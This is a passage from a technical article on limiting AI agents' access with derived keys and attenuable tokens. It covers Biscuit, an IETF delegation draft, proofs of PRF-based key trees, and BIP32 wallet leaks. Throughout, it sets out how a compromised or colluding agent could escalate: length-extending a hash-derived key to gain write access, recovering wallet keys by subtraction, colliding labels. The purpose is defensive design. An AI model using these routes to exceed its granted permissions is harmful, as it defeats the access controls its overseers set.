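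Public-key signatures remove the danger because anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot make one. AWS uses them in SigV4a, a variant of its signing method for requests that several regions need to verify. SigV4a derives a private key from the secret access key by a similar one-way step, and AWS needs to store only the public key. However, the customer's software uses the same private key for every request, whereas the HMAC chain produces a separate key for each date, region and service. An agent that received the private key could sign requests for any day and any service that the account's policies allow.

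### Chains of public-key signatures

Biscuit was meant to let a holder narrow a token alone and let anyone verify the result. The first version used aggregated signatures, which combine several people's signatures on several messages into one. The developers found this method complex to implement and tedious to audit. For version 2.0 they proposed a simpler method, in a text reproduced on RustRepo, a directory of software projects.

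In that method, the issuer writes the permissions in a block of data and generates a new key pair. It signs the block together with the new public key, then gives the holder the token and the new private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a second block containing a restriction, generates another key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the private key it received. It then passes on the token with only the newest private key. A verifier checks the first block with the issuer's public key, then checks each later block with the public key signed alongside the previous one.

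*Auth Biscuit*, the Hackage documentation for a Haskell library, starts its example with a token that lets user_1234 use file1 until a certain date. A holder then adds a block that restricts the token to requests from the same machine. As with macaroons, the verifier must enforce every check in every block. The holder must keep the earlier private key secret, because a recipient who had it could remove the last block. The library also lets a holder seal a token by replacing the final private key with a signature. According to Hackage, nobody can narrow a sealed token further, though anyone who has it can still pass on a copy.

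The keys in a Biscuit token are all generated at random rather than derived from one another. Biscuit achieves the aim of one-way derivation with signatures instead, because a holder cannot forge the signature needed to remove a restriction.

Speed used to be a good reason to prefer HMAC. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA (then the usual public-key method) and 54,000 microseconds to generate a new RSA key pair. At that rate, a server could make at most 18 key pairs per second, so it could hardly make one for every delegation. Biscuit's developers proposed Ed25519, a newer signature method in which any random string of the right length can serve as a private key, so generating a new key takes little computation.

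### Rules for narrowing an agent's token

The most detailed proposal for AI agents also uses a chain of signatures. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body that maintains OAuth. The draft has a single author, who works at the company Tenuo, and it expires on 17 December 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it.

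In Niyikiza's example, an agent receives a token, valid for an hour, that lets it read the third- and fourth-quarter reports and search an index without restriction. From this token, the agent derives one that lets a sub-agent read only the third-quarter report, omits the search tool and expires after half an hour. The sub-agent generates its own key pair and supplies the public key, which goes into the token, so no private key is transferred.

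For each link in the chain, the verifier checks that:

- the holder of the parent token signed the child token;
- the child is one step further from the root, and within a maximum depth that no holder can raise;
- the child expires no later than its parent;
- the child lists no tool that its parent lacks, and restricts the arguments at least as tightly;
- the child contains a hash of its parent.

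The agent that finally calls a tool must also sign the call with its own private key, which is a form of proof of possession.

The rule about tools and arguments works differently from caveats. In a macaroon, restrictions accumulate and all of them apply, so adding text can never widen the permission as long as the service enforces each one. In Niyikiza's design, every token states its permissions afresh, so an agent permitted only to read two reports can sign a token for the payroll, and the signature will be valid. The only protection is the verifier's check that the child token allows no more than its parent. Niyikiza acknowledges that a verifier that omits this check or gets it wrong provides no containment. The check is also the new part of the design, and its formal verification was still in progress in June 2026.

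Some permissions are harder to compare than others. Numerical limits are simple, since 50 is tighter than 100. But if the parent allows either of two files, the verifier must reject a child that allows "anything except the fourth-quarter report", because that rule, though worded as a restriction, would also allow other files, such as the payroll. Folder names are also hard to compare. The path "/data/../payroll" begins with "/data/" but leads out of that folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". Niyikiza excludes folder rules from the core design. Anyone who wants them has to register a precise comparison method that never accepts a wider permission as a narrower one. A verifier that meets an unknown kind of restriction must refuse the request.

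If the parent token restricts any argument of a tool, the child must list exactly the same arguments, because the verifier refuses any call containing an argument that the token does not list. For example, a parent that lists only "path" forbids calls that also specify "format", but a child that listed both would authorize them.

In *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025), a system for verifying identity and permissions without a network, the permission at the end of a chain is whatever all its links have in common. An agent that signs a token granting more permission than it has therefore passes on nothing extra, and the verifier does not need to detect the attempt. This is closer to how caveats work, and seems the safer default where the verifier can compute the overlap. Niyikiza's stricter rule has the advantage that an attempt to widen a permission produces an error that somebody can investigate.

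The hash of the parent token ties a child token to one parent. Without it, if an agent had two tokens for different tasks, both bound to the same key, and derived a child from the first, someone could present the child as if it came from the second, provided the permissions were compatible. The record would then connect the action with the wrong task. Macaroons, which use HMAC chains, do not need this hash because the parent's signature is the key used to compute the child's signature.

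Niyikiza forbids HMAC for signing these tokens, arguing that a shared secret cannot bind a token to one holder. This objection makes sense for agents that work across several organizations, but it is weaker inside one service.

### Asking a server instead

IETF's *RFC 8693* defines token exchange, the standard OAuth procedure for getting a narrower token from a server. Typically, a service that has received a token with a request exchanges it for another that is suitable for calling a second service. The new token may be narrower, but this depends on the server's policy, because the standard leaves the meaning and security of the tokens to those who deploy it.

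| | HMAC chain | Signature chain | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify? | Whoever has the root key, or a derived key that covers the request | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The issuing server, or services with its public key if it signs tokens |
| Can a verifier forge credentials? | Yes, within the reach of its key | No | Not with only a public key |
| Who can narrow? | Any holder | Any permitted holder | The server, at a holder's request |
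| Who must be online for narrowing? | Nobody else | Nobody else | The server |

Having to contact the server becomes a burden when agents delegate often. AWS has a service that issues temporary credentials, which a customer can restrict to a single operation on a single file. However, each credential requires a call to the service, AWS limits the number of calls, and no credential can last less than 15 minutes. A customer can instead sign a link to the same file locally, and AWS considers a lifetime of 60 seconds practical under the right conditions.

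Involving the server also has benefits, because it can refuse a delegation that looks wrong, apply a policy that changed a minute ago, and record which agent received what. These records are not yet as useful as they could be. OAuth has a standard field for naming who acts on whose behalf, but McGuinness (2026) points out in another Internet-Draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that there is no consistent way to use it across token types, so systems represent delegated agents differently.

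Because a holder can narrow a credential without telling anyone, it is hard to cancel one agent's access. In Amoeba, the owner of a file could ask the server to replace R, which cancelled every capability for the file. A service can cancel a macaroon by deleting the root key that belongs to its nonce, but this also cancels every macaroon derived from it. To cut off a single sub-agent, the orchestrator needs to have planned ahead, for instance by adding a third-party caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service, which then has to be online. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft, calls the trade-off inherent in checking tokens offline, and recommends short lifetimes, though a sub-agent with a five-minute token can still do damage for up to five minutes after the user notices a problem.

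## What the security proofs establish

Derived keys limit an agent only if the agent cannot compute the keys it was not given. Cryptographers support the claim that it cannot by giving a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on a large system, such as a tree of keys, into a successful attack on one small component, such as HMAC. If no feasible computation breaks the component, none breaks the system. The reduction does not depend on how the attack works or who devised it, so it applies to a very capable AI agent as much as to a simple program.

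### The game and the extraction argument

Chan defines a PRF f through a game between a referee and a player:

1. The referee picks a secret key s at random.
2. The player submits any inputs it likes and receives the value of f_s on each.
3. The player names a new input x. The referee returns a string y, which is either f_s(x) or a random string of the same length.
4. The player answers 1 if it thinks y is real, and 0 otherwise.

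The player's advantage is

| Pr[answer is 1 when y = f_s(x)] − Pr[answer is 1 when y is random] |.

A player's advantage is zero if it always answers 1 and one if it is always right. The function is a PRF if every feasible strategy has a negligible advantage, and ε is the largest advantage any feasible strategy achieves. For an agent, the inputs are labels, the answers are the keys it has collected, and x is the label of a folder it may not open.

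Suppose a program can extract a parent key k from the derived key k′ = f_k(r ‖ r′). Chan uses it to win the game. The player names r ‖ r′ as the new input, runs the program on the returned string, and gets a candidate for k. The player then computes f on r ‖ r′ under the candidate. If the result matches the string, the player answers that the string is real. Otherwise, the player guesses at random.

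This check can give a false positive when keys and outputs have the same length. A random string then often matches some key by coincidence (about 63% of the time, if f behaves like a randomly chosen function), and a good enough program might find that key. To guard against this, the player can ask beforehand for the value of f on another label and test the candidate there too, where a coincidental key will almost certainly fail. A program that extracts k once in a thousand attempts then gives the player an advantage of about 1 in 2,000, far more than a PRF allows.

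### Five derivations in a row

An agent's key is usually several derivations below the root. Chan proves that a key is still hard to distinguish from a random string after t derivations, because an attacker's advantage is at most tε.

In the encrypted archive, the user's software starts from the root key R and computes in turn k₁ for /invoices, k₂ for /invoices/2026, k₃ for that year's March folder, k₄ for a travel folder inside it, and k₅ for a rail folder inside that. The proof uses six versions of this chain. Version 0 is the real one. In version 1, k₁ is a fresh random string, and the software computes the other four keys from it as usual. In version 2, k₂ is the random string, and the software computes the last three keys from it. This continues to version 5, in which k₅ is random.

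Anyone who could tell version 0 from version 1 could tell an output of f under R from a random string, so these versions differ by at most ε. In version 1, k₁ is a random key that the attacker never sees, just as R was, so versions 1 and 2 also differ by at most ε. Five such steps lead from the real k₅ to a random string, so those two differ by at most 5ε. If ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, this bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸. Even a million derivations would multiply ε by only about 2²⁰, so depth is not a practical concern.

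However, this theorem assumes the attacker sees only the last key in the chain. An attacker who has taken over several agents sees keys from different branches and levels, and may hold a key derived directly from the target key.

### Recovering a key and recognizing one

A key can be impossible to recover and still poorly protected. Chan gives the example of a one-way function f from which a designer builds another,

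f′(x₁ ‖ x₂) = x₁ ‖ f(x₂).

The new function is one-way too, because nobody can find x₂. But it prints x₁, half of its input, in plain view.

Crampton and colleagues call resistance to key recovery essentially the weakest requirement such a scheme might have to meet. Key indistinguishability is stronger and requires that a coalition without access to a key cannot tell it from a random string. Encryption needs this stronger property because the security proofs for encryption methods assume a random key. An attacker who could break the encryption under a derived key but not under a random one could tell the two apart. If the keys are indistinguishable, the guarantee for random keys therefore also holds for derived keys.

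A tree can meet the weaker requirement and fail the stronger one. Suppose the key for each folder both encrypts the folder's files and derives the keys of its subfolders. The sub-agent with B, the key for /invoices/2026, can then test any guess g at A, the key for /invoices, by computing

f_g("/invoices" ‖ "/invoices/2026")

and comparing the result with B. This will not find A, because there are 2²⁵⁶ candidates to try. But if the sub-agent is handed one string and asked whether it is A or a random string, a single computation gives the answer. A does not look random to the sub-agent, so the standard proof no longer applies to the files encrypted under A. That is a gap in the guarantee rather than a known way to read the files, though a designer has no good reason to leave it open.

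Crampton and colleagues close it by giving every label two values: a secret s, used only for derivation, and a key κ, used only for data. The owner picks s(root) at random and computes, for each child y of a label x,

s(y) = F(s(x), y),

κ(y) = F(s(y), y),

where F is a PRF. They credit Atallah and colleagues with the main idea of separating derivation from encryption. The sub-agent now holds s("/invoices/2026"), which is the output of F under s("/invoices") on one input. The key for the files in /invoices is the output of the same function on a different input. By the definition of a PRF, the sub-agent's value is no help in recognizing that key.

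The separation also lets the owner grant a narrower permission. An agent with only κ("/invoices") can read the files stored directly in that folder, but it cannot derive the key for any subfolder, including one created later.

### Coalitions

The theorem that Crampton and colleagues prove about this construction assumes a very well-supplied attacker. It receives every value in the tree except those that would make the answer trivial, and must then tell the target's key from a random string. If the target is /invoices/2026, the attacker starts with the following:

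| Label | Derivation secret s | Data key κ |
|---|---|---|
| / | Withheld | Given |
| /medical | Given | Given |
| /invoices | Withheld | Given |
| /invoices/2025 | Given | Given |
| /invoices/2026 | Withheld | Real or random |
| /invoices/2026/march | Given | Given |

The attacker's advantage is still at most the sum of 2c advantages against F, where c is no larger than the number of labels. For an archive with 1,000 labels and an ε of 2⁻¹²⁸, this bound is less than 2⁻¹¹⁷.

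The theorem's attacker receives everything that a coalition not entitled to the target could hold, so the theorem covers every such coalition. An attacker who controls 500 sub-agents can open every branch that any of them can open, but pooling their keys doesn't open any others. This matters for AI agents because copies of one model that read the same poisoned web page may all start working for the same attacker.

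The limit applies to keys, not to everything a coalition can work out from the data. For example, two recipients of separate TimeCrypt intervals can pool their keys to decrypt the total for the gap between the intervals, unless the owner has enabled Burkhalter and colleagues' fix.

### Attackers who choose their target late

The attacker in that theorem is static: it chooses its target before it sees any keys. A dynamic attacker chooses a target folder after seeing what it has stolen, which is closer to what an intruder would do with a collection of compromised agents.

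Crampton and colleagues cite a proof that the two definitions are equivalent up to a polynomial factor. The usual proof constructs a static attacker that guesses the dynamic attacker's target in advance. In a tree with 1,000 labels, the guess is right one time in 1,000, so a dynamic attacker's advantage is at most 1,000 times a static one's. This raises the bound for the archive from 2⁻¹¹⁷ to about 2⁻¹⁰⁷, which is still negligible.

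Guessing weakens the proof's guarantee more when the tree has an enormous number of possible inputs, as in the theory of constrained PRFs. In Boneh and Waters's security game for these, the attacker can request single outputs as well as constrained keys. It must then distinguish a random string from the output on an input that none of these covers. *Delegatable Pseudorandom Functions and Applications* (Kiayias, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2013) and *Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions* (Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan, 2014) independently introduced the same concept.

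All three groups observed that the binary tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already works as a constrained PRF for prefixes. Only its leaves serve as outputs, and leaves have no children, so the tree separates derivation secrets from usable keys without any extra step.

Kiayias and colleagues also wanted to hide which range a set of keys covers. In the tree with eight time slots, slots 2 to 6 need three keys, but slots 0 to 4, a range of the same length, need only two, so the number of keys can reveal something about where the range lies. They designed a covering method in which the number and levels of the keys depend only on the range's length.

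These early proofs for the binary tree covered static attackers. Extending them to dynamic attackers by guessing multiplies the bound by 2ᴺ, where N is the number of bits in an input. For TimeCrypt's tree of about a billion leaves, N is 30, so an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸ becomes 2⁻⁹⁸. With 256-bit inputs, the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing. *Adaptive Security of Constrained PRFs* (Fuchsbauer, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2014) reduced the factor to roughly q^(log N), where q is the number of requests the attacker makes. For 1,000 requests and 256-bit inputs, that is about 2⁸⁰. These factors measure how much the proofs lose and don't correspond to any known attack, but a designer who wants a proven margin has a reason to keep trees small.

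### The argument for macaroons

A macaroon's signature is the last value in a chain of HMACs, so the argument for its security resembles Chan's. The root key K is random, so s₀ looks random to anyone without K, and s₁ looks random to anyone without K or s₀. Deleting a caveat requires the previous signature, and the extraction argument rules out recovering it. Changing the caveat requires the HMAC of a new input with that previous signature as the key, which amounts to predicting the output of a PRF.

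Macaroons require HMAC to be a pseudorandom function (PRF), a stronger property than message authentication needs, because each signature becomes a key when a holder adds a caveat. A function could produce tags that nobody can forge and still begin every tag with a hundred zeros. Those tags would work for checking messages but would be bad keys for the next link.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (Adriana López-Alt, 2013) gives formal definitions and proofs. In outline, an attacker who has collected some macaroons breaks the scheme by getting the service to accept one that could not be made just by adding caveats to those. The paper proves the HMAC construction secure under this definition and treats the protocol for discharging third-party caveats separately.

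Third-party caveats need authenticated encryption, which lets the recipient detect any change to an encrypted text. Some other encryption methods hide a text but let an outsider alter it in predictable ways. A sub-agent might then change "invoice 31" to "invoice 37" in the item it carries to the approval app, without being able to read the rest, and the app would ask the user about the wrong invoice. The service should reject the resulting discharge because it belongs to the altered item, but authenticated encryption lets the app refuse the item before asking the user.

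In the design by Birgisson and colleagues, the macaroon's current signature also has two uses when a holder adds a third-party caveat. It encrypts the key r for the service and serves as the HMAC key for the next signature. Crampton and colleagues avoid this kind of double use, and a cautious designer could do the same here by deriving separate keys for the encryption and the chain.

### What the proofs take for granted

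The proofs hold under four assumptions, and an error in any of them can undo the protection.

- **The root key is random.** If the user computes it from a password that is one of a billion likely ones, the holder of any derived key can try all billion and check each against its own key.
- **The parent stays secret.** This includes every derivation secret above the agent's own. A copy in a log file or in the agent's working memory is enough to break the assumption.
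- **The function is a PRF.** For HMAC, Mihir Bellare's *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006) reduces this to assumptions about the compression function, the small mixing step inside the hash. Confidence in that step comes from years of failed attacks.
- **The verifier is correct.** It must recompute the right key and enforce what the label or caveat means. In an encrypted archive without a verifier, the owner must instead have a correct list of who is entitled to what.

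The proofs hold however intelligent the attacker is, but only if the function is a PRF, and an intelligent attacker might discover that it isn't. AI systems have begun to do research of this kind. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The result is relevant to key derivation because Chan lists a function built from AES, alongside HMAC, as a suitable PRF. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack reaches seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous method. It still needs an impractical number of chosen messages and does not break the full cipher. An 800-fold speedup is equivalent to removing less than ten bits of key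 length, so it would take many such improvements, extended to all ten rounds, to threaten a derived key.

### Quantum search

A large quantum computer could search for a key faster than an ordinary computer. Grover's algorithm, the standard method, finds a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take around 10²² years at a billion steps per second. A hundred machines working in parallel would finish only ten times sooner. A 128-bit key would take only about 2⁶⁴ steps to find, which is a good reason to derive 256-bit keys.

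RSA and elliptic curves are much more vulnerable to quantum computers than HMAC is. Shor's algorithm exploits their mathematical structure to recover the private key directly, so making the keys somewhat longer helps little. HMAC has no comparable structure that anyone knows how to exploit.

### The announcement of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, had also said in a joint statement that the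 discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

An announcement that names no algorithm cannot establish whether HMAC is broken or sound. Most of the available clues point to elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) examined the methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) had just told operators of classified systems to look for, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) interprets the advice similarly and notes that RSA with long keys remains acceptable. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened.

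Later reports are more direct, though secondhand. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken, in cryptographers' sense of the word. On December 8, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarized a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. By that account, Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November.

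The NSA's list contains only public-key methods, and HMAC's absence from it is weak evidence that HMAC is safe. The passage that Valsorda quotes is an instruction for operators to record what they use for key establishment, signatures and certificates, so the list would probably omit HMAC whether or not it was safe. Anthropic and OpenAI's assurance about the post-quantum standards is better evidence. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature method built entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256 and HMAC. A serious weakness in either would be hard to reconcile with the assurance. NIST (2026) has also said it is confident in these standards, although Soghoian observes that its sentence seems to refer to Anthropic's published work on lattices, a different kind of mathematics, rather than to the undisclosed findings.

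If the reports about elliptic curves are right, they reverse part of the comparison between HMAC chains and signature chains. Biscuit uses Ed25519, one of the 256-bit curve methods that Valsorda thinks are affected. A verifier that could compute the issuer's private key from the public one could forge tokens, which public-key signatures were supposed to prevent. Developers can switch to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, but the signature and public key in each link of a chain would grow from 96 bytes to 3,732, even in its smallest standard version.

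Derived keys can also be exposed during delivery. If a user sends an agent a key over a connection protected only by a weak elliptic curve, an eavesdropper who recorded the connection may be able to read the key later without attacking HMAC. This hardly matters for a credential that expired after five minutes, but a key to encrypted files can still decrypt them years afterwards.

### The claim that the proofs support

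For the construction with separate derivation secrets and data keys, the proofs support this sentence: *If the owner picks the root key at random and F is a PRF, no coalition that lacks both a key and every secret from which that key can be computed can tell it from a random string by any feasible computation, except with negligible advantage.* Set against the five outcomes that people call escalation, it gives these results:

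| Outcome | What follows from the proofs |
|---|---|
| Recovering the parent key | Infeasible by computation, since anyone who could extract the parent could win the PRF game |
| Obtaining a sibling key or a wider key | Infeasible by computation, even for holders who pool their keys; finding a stored copy remains possible |
| Removing a restriction | Infeasible if the restriction is an input to the derivation and the verifier enforces it |
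| Getting a party with wider authority to act | No protection, because that party uses a key it rightfully holds |
| Using a permission for an unintended purpose | No protection, because the agent's own key is sufficient |

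## Derivation rules that fail

Those proofs cover keys that a PRF computes from a random, secret parent key, with a different input for each derived key. Programmers also derive keys in ways that break these conditions, and the holder of such a key may be able to work out the parent key, part of it, or the key for another permission. None of the mistakes below involves a broken PRF. Some use HMAC, which works as designed, so replacing it with a stronger function would not help.

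### A one-way function that reveals half the parent

Chan's one-way function f′(x₁ ‖ x₂) = x₁ ‖ f(x₂) would make a poor derivation rule because it copies half its input into its output. For a toy parent key of 1011 0110, if f turns 0110 into 1101, the derived key is 1011 1101, so its holder knows the parent's first four bits. Every later descendant also starts with 1011.

With a 256-bit parent key, the hidden half still has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to try. But the holder of a derived key may not need the hidden half, because some programs split a key in two, encrypting files with the first half and using the second to detect tampering. In such a program, f′ would put the parent's encryption key inside every derived key, so any agent with a derived key could read all the parent's files.

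Chan notes that authentication schemes have long used one-way functions to link messages, which may tempt designers to link keys the same way. Using a PRF with the parent key as its secret key fixes the problem, because a PRF cannot copy half its key into its output as a one-way function can. If it did, all its outputs would start with the same 128 bits, and an attacker could easily distinguish them from random strings.

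### A leaked child key in a Bitcoin wallet

A Bitcoin wallet holds private keys, and whoever has one can spend the money at the matching address. *Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets* (Wuille, 2012) defines BIP32, a standard that many popular wallets follow to compute all their keys from a single seed. One aim of the standard was to let an online shop's server create a new address for every customer without holding any private keys, so that a thief who broke in could see payments but not take them.

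Elliptic curves make this possible. A private key k is a number, and its public key is K = k·G, where G is a fixed point on the curve. If the owner adds t to the private key, the public key becomes K + t·G, which anyone who knows K and t can compute. In ordinary, or non-hardened, derivation, the wallet takes

t = the left half of HMAC-SHA512(c, K ‖ i),

where i is the child's number and c, the chain code, is 32 extra bytes that accompany the key. The child's private key is k + t, modulo a fixed public number n. The pair (K, c) is called the extended public key, and it is what the shop's server receives.

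Anyone with the extended public key can therefore compute t. Suppose n is 101, the parent's private key is 37 and t is 58, so the child's private key is 95. If the child's key leaks to someone who has the parent's extended public key, they can subtract 58 to get 37, then compute the private key of every other child.

Adding more generations does not protect the first parent's key. If the child has a child of its own with an offset of 20, the grandchild's key is 95 + 20 − 101 = 14. Subtracting both offsets from 14 gives −64, which is 37 modulo 101, the first parent's key.

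HMAC's output is unpredictable only to someone who lacks the HMAC key. Here that key is c, which the wallet's owner has given to the server. An attacker without c cannot compute the offset and, according to Wuille, would need 2²⁵⁶ steps to find the parent from the child's extended private key. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) describes recovering a parent key from a child as impossible because the derivation is one-way. For non-hardened keys, this is true only while the extended public key stays secret.

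Wuille's standard warns about this weakness, but it is easy to miss because each key seems safe to share on its own. Gutoski and Stebila (2015), in *Hierarchical deterministic Bitcoin wallets that tolerate key leakage*, imagine a company treasurer who gives each department manager a child private key and an auditor the master public key. The auditor can see the money but not spend it, and each manager can spend only their own department's funds. But if the auditor and one manager cooperate, they can take all the company's funds. Similarly, if a company gave its AI agents child keys and put the extended public key in a dashboard for monitoring their balances, an attacker who obtained one agent's key and the dashboard's settings could empty the whole wallet.

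### Hardened derivation and its alternatives

In April 2013, Wuille added a second rule, later named hardened derivation, which replaces the parent's public key with its private key in the hash:

t = the left half of HMAC-SHA512(c, 0x00 ‖ k ‖ i).

With hardened derivation, computing the offset requires the parent's private key, so an attacker can't recover that key from a leaked child private key and the parent's extended public key. BIP32's default layout hardens the level that separates a wallet's accounts, which stops a leak in one account from reaching the others.

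Hardening also removes the feature the online shop wanted, because a server with only the extended public key can no longer create new addresses. *Arcula* (2019) calls the original flaw a privilege escalation vulnerability and proposes a wallet meant to prevent escalation while still letting others derive public keys.

Gutoski and Stebila keep the feature by using m master private keys. Each child private key is the sum of these master keys, each multiplied by a public number that comes from a hash. For example, with n = 101 and master keys 37 and 20, a child with multipliers 3 and 5 has the key 3 × 37 + 5 × 20 = 211, or 9 modulo 101. Someone who steals this child key has one equation with two unknowns, and 101 pairs of master keys fit it. A second stolen child key would normally give the thief the other equation needed to find both master keys.

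The wallet therefore tolerates fewer than m leaks, and its master public key grows in proportion to m. A company with t departments needs m to be greater than t. An agent that keeps starting new sub-agents has no fixed number of them, so its designer would have to guess how many keys might leak before anyone replaced the master keys. The proof shows that recovering all the master keys is at least as hard as a variant of the discrete logarithm problem, but it does not rule out recovering one additional child key.

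Das, Erwig and colleagues (2021) published the first formal analysis of BIP32 as it stands. Erwig's thesis explains that in their model an attacker can steal hardened private keys, but non-hardened ones are assumed never to leak because the owner keeps them on offline devices. The proof therefore does not cover the subtraction attack. Suppose Bitcoin's signatures have 128 bits of security, the wallet has about a million keys, and some 16,000 hardened keys leak. The proof then guarantees 91 bits, meaning that forging a signature should take about 2⁹¹ steps. Multiplying by the offset instead of adding it would raise the guarantee to 111 bits but would not repair the leak, because an attacker could divide instead of subtracting.

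Offline devices can also fail, so *BIP32-Compatible Threshold Wallets* (Das, Erwig and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting each non-hardened private key among several devices. A set number of them must cooperate to sign, and an attacker who controls fewer learns nothing useful. Anyone who assembles a complete child key can still do the subtraction, but no single device holds a complete child key.

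All these repairs assume that Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic curve is secure, but December's reports suggest that 256-bit curves may be weak. If an attacker could compute private keys from public ones, an extended public key would be enough to compute every non-hardened private key below it, even if no child key had leaked. Hardened derivation would still prevent an attacker from using a child key to find its parent, because it relies on HMAC.

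### What current agent wallets use

Wallets for AI agents still use BIP32, often with non-hardened keys at the bottom of the tree. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a wallet whose keys follow BIP32 and a companion standard, BIP44. *EthVault* (2025), a hardware wallet design, gives the BIP44 path as

m / purpose′ / coin_type′ / account′ / change / address_index,

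where the apostrophes mark hardened steps. The last two steps have none. If a developer gave an agent the private key for one address holding $50, anyone with that key and the account's extended public key could spend from every address in the account.

The wallet in *Safety Invariants* never gives the agent a private key. It keeps the seed encrypted outside the agent and briefly derives a key when it needs to sign. The Open Wallet Standard, which the payments company MoonPay (2026) released in March for AI agents, also keeps private keys away from the agent. According to Live Bitcoin News' *New Open Wallet Standard Solves Crypto Key Chaos for AI Agents*, it serves several blockchains from one seed. *Agentic wallets*, documentation from the wallet provider Turnkey, describes agents that share a wallet, each with its own API key and policies instead of its own wallet key. In these designs,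 the software that decides what to sign sets the agent's limits, and the derivation rule matters mainly if that software leaks a key.

Some newer designs avoid the non-hardened rule. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, derives keys from a secret root and a description of the key's purpose, using HKDF, a standard method built from HMAC. Oasis Network's *Standard account key generation* follows a standard that allows only hardened derivation for Ed25519 keys, so a developer cannot choose the unsafe rule by mistake.

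Some designs need non-hardened derivation. *DAO to (Anonymous) DAO Transactions* (2026) describes a payment design for organizations that run on a blockchain, in which the sender computes a new public key for the recipient. The design therefore keeps the additive rule and splits the private key among several parties.

### Hashing the key and the label together

A programmer unfamiliar with HMAC might derive a key by hashing the parent key followed by the label, H(K ‖ label). With SHA-256 and many other common hash functions, the holder of one such key can compute others without knowing K.

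SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, updates an internal state with each block, and outputs the final state as the hash. Anyone who has the hash can load it back in as the state and continue with more input, which is called length extension.

Suppose a service gives an agent

D = SHA-256(K ‖ "/invoices&access=read"),

where K is 32 bytes long. The key and label occupy 53 bytes, and SHA-256 fills the other 11 with padding that anyone can work out. The agent starts from D, feeds in "&access=write", and obtains

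D′ = SHA-256(K ‖ "/invoices&access=read" ‖ padding ‖ "&access=write").

The agent then presents D′ with the longer label. The service computes the same value from K and accepts the key. If its software ignores the padding and lets the last "access" setting override the first, the agent can now write to the folder.

The agent has predicted the function's output on a new input without inverting SHA-256 or learning anything about K. A PRF is supposed to prevent such predictions, so H(K ‖ label) is not a PRF when labels vary in length. TimeCrypt also uses an ordinary hash in its key tree, but all its inputs have the same length, so an extended input never corresponds to a key in the tree.

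HMAC prevents the attack by hashing twice. The agent sees only the outer hash, which hides the inner state the agent would need to extend the label. Continuing from the outer hash produces a value that is not the HMAC of any label. SHA-3, a newer hash function, does not have this weakness because its output does not reveal its whole internal state.

Chan's paper suggests computing f_k(x) as h(k ‖ x), where h "denotes the HMAC function". HMAC takes the key and the message as separate inputs, so the safe form is HMAC(k, x). A programmer who takes h to be a plain hash will implement the formula as written, which is unsafe.

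### Two permissions with the same label

HMAC always gives the same output for the same key and input, so if a designer accidentally writes two permissions as the same text, both permissions get the same key.

Suppose a service derives each folder's key by joining the customer's number to the folder's number without a separator. It computes HMAC(K, "123") for both customer 1's folder 23 and customer 12's folder 3, so an agent working for customer 1 can open customer 12's folder. Chan's rule also joins two labels without a separator, but the first label always belongs to the parent key in use, so two different children cannot produce the same text. Adding more fields of varying length removes this protection.

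The fix is to encode the fields so that the service can split each input back into them in only one way. It can put each field's length in front of the field or give every field a fixed length. BIP32 uses four bytes for the child's number. Hardened derivation puts a zero byte before the private key, while the public key in non-hardened derivation always starts with 2 or 3, so the two rules never hash the same input. Wang joins named fields with colons, which is safe only if nobody can insert a colon into a field and make it look like two.

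### A tag that is also a key

The encrypted archive could fail in a similar way if its software used the root key R for a second purpose. Suppose the software also issues receipts: an agent submits any text and gets back HMAC(R, text) as proof of submission. The software joins the labels "/" and "/medical" to derive the medical folder's key, which is HMAC(R, "//medical"). An agent that submits the text "//medical" would therefore receive that key as its receipt.

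The agent never learns R, and HMAC remains a sound PRF. But a PRF's outputs are unpredictable only for inputs an attacker has not already queried, and here the software gave the agent the output. The owner can prevent this by deriving separate keys from R for receipts and folders, and using R for nothing else. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *Non-wallet usage of keys derived from BIP-32 trees* applies the same principle to wallets by reserving a separate hardened branch for keys with other uses, so the owner still has only one seed to back up.

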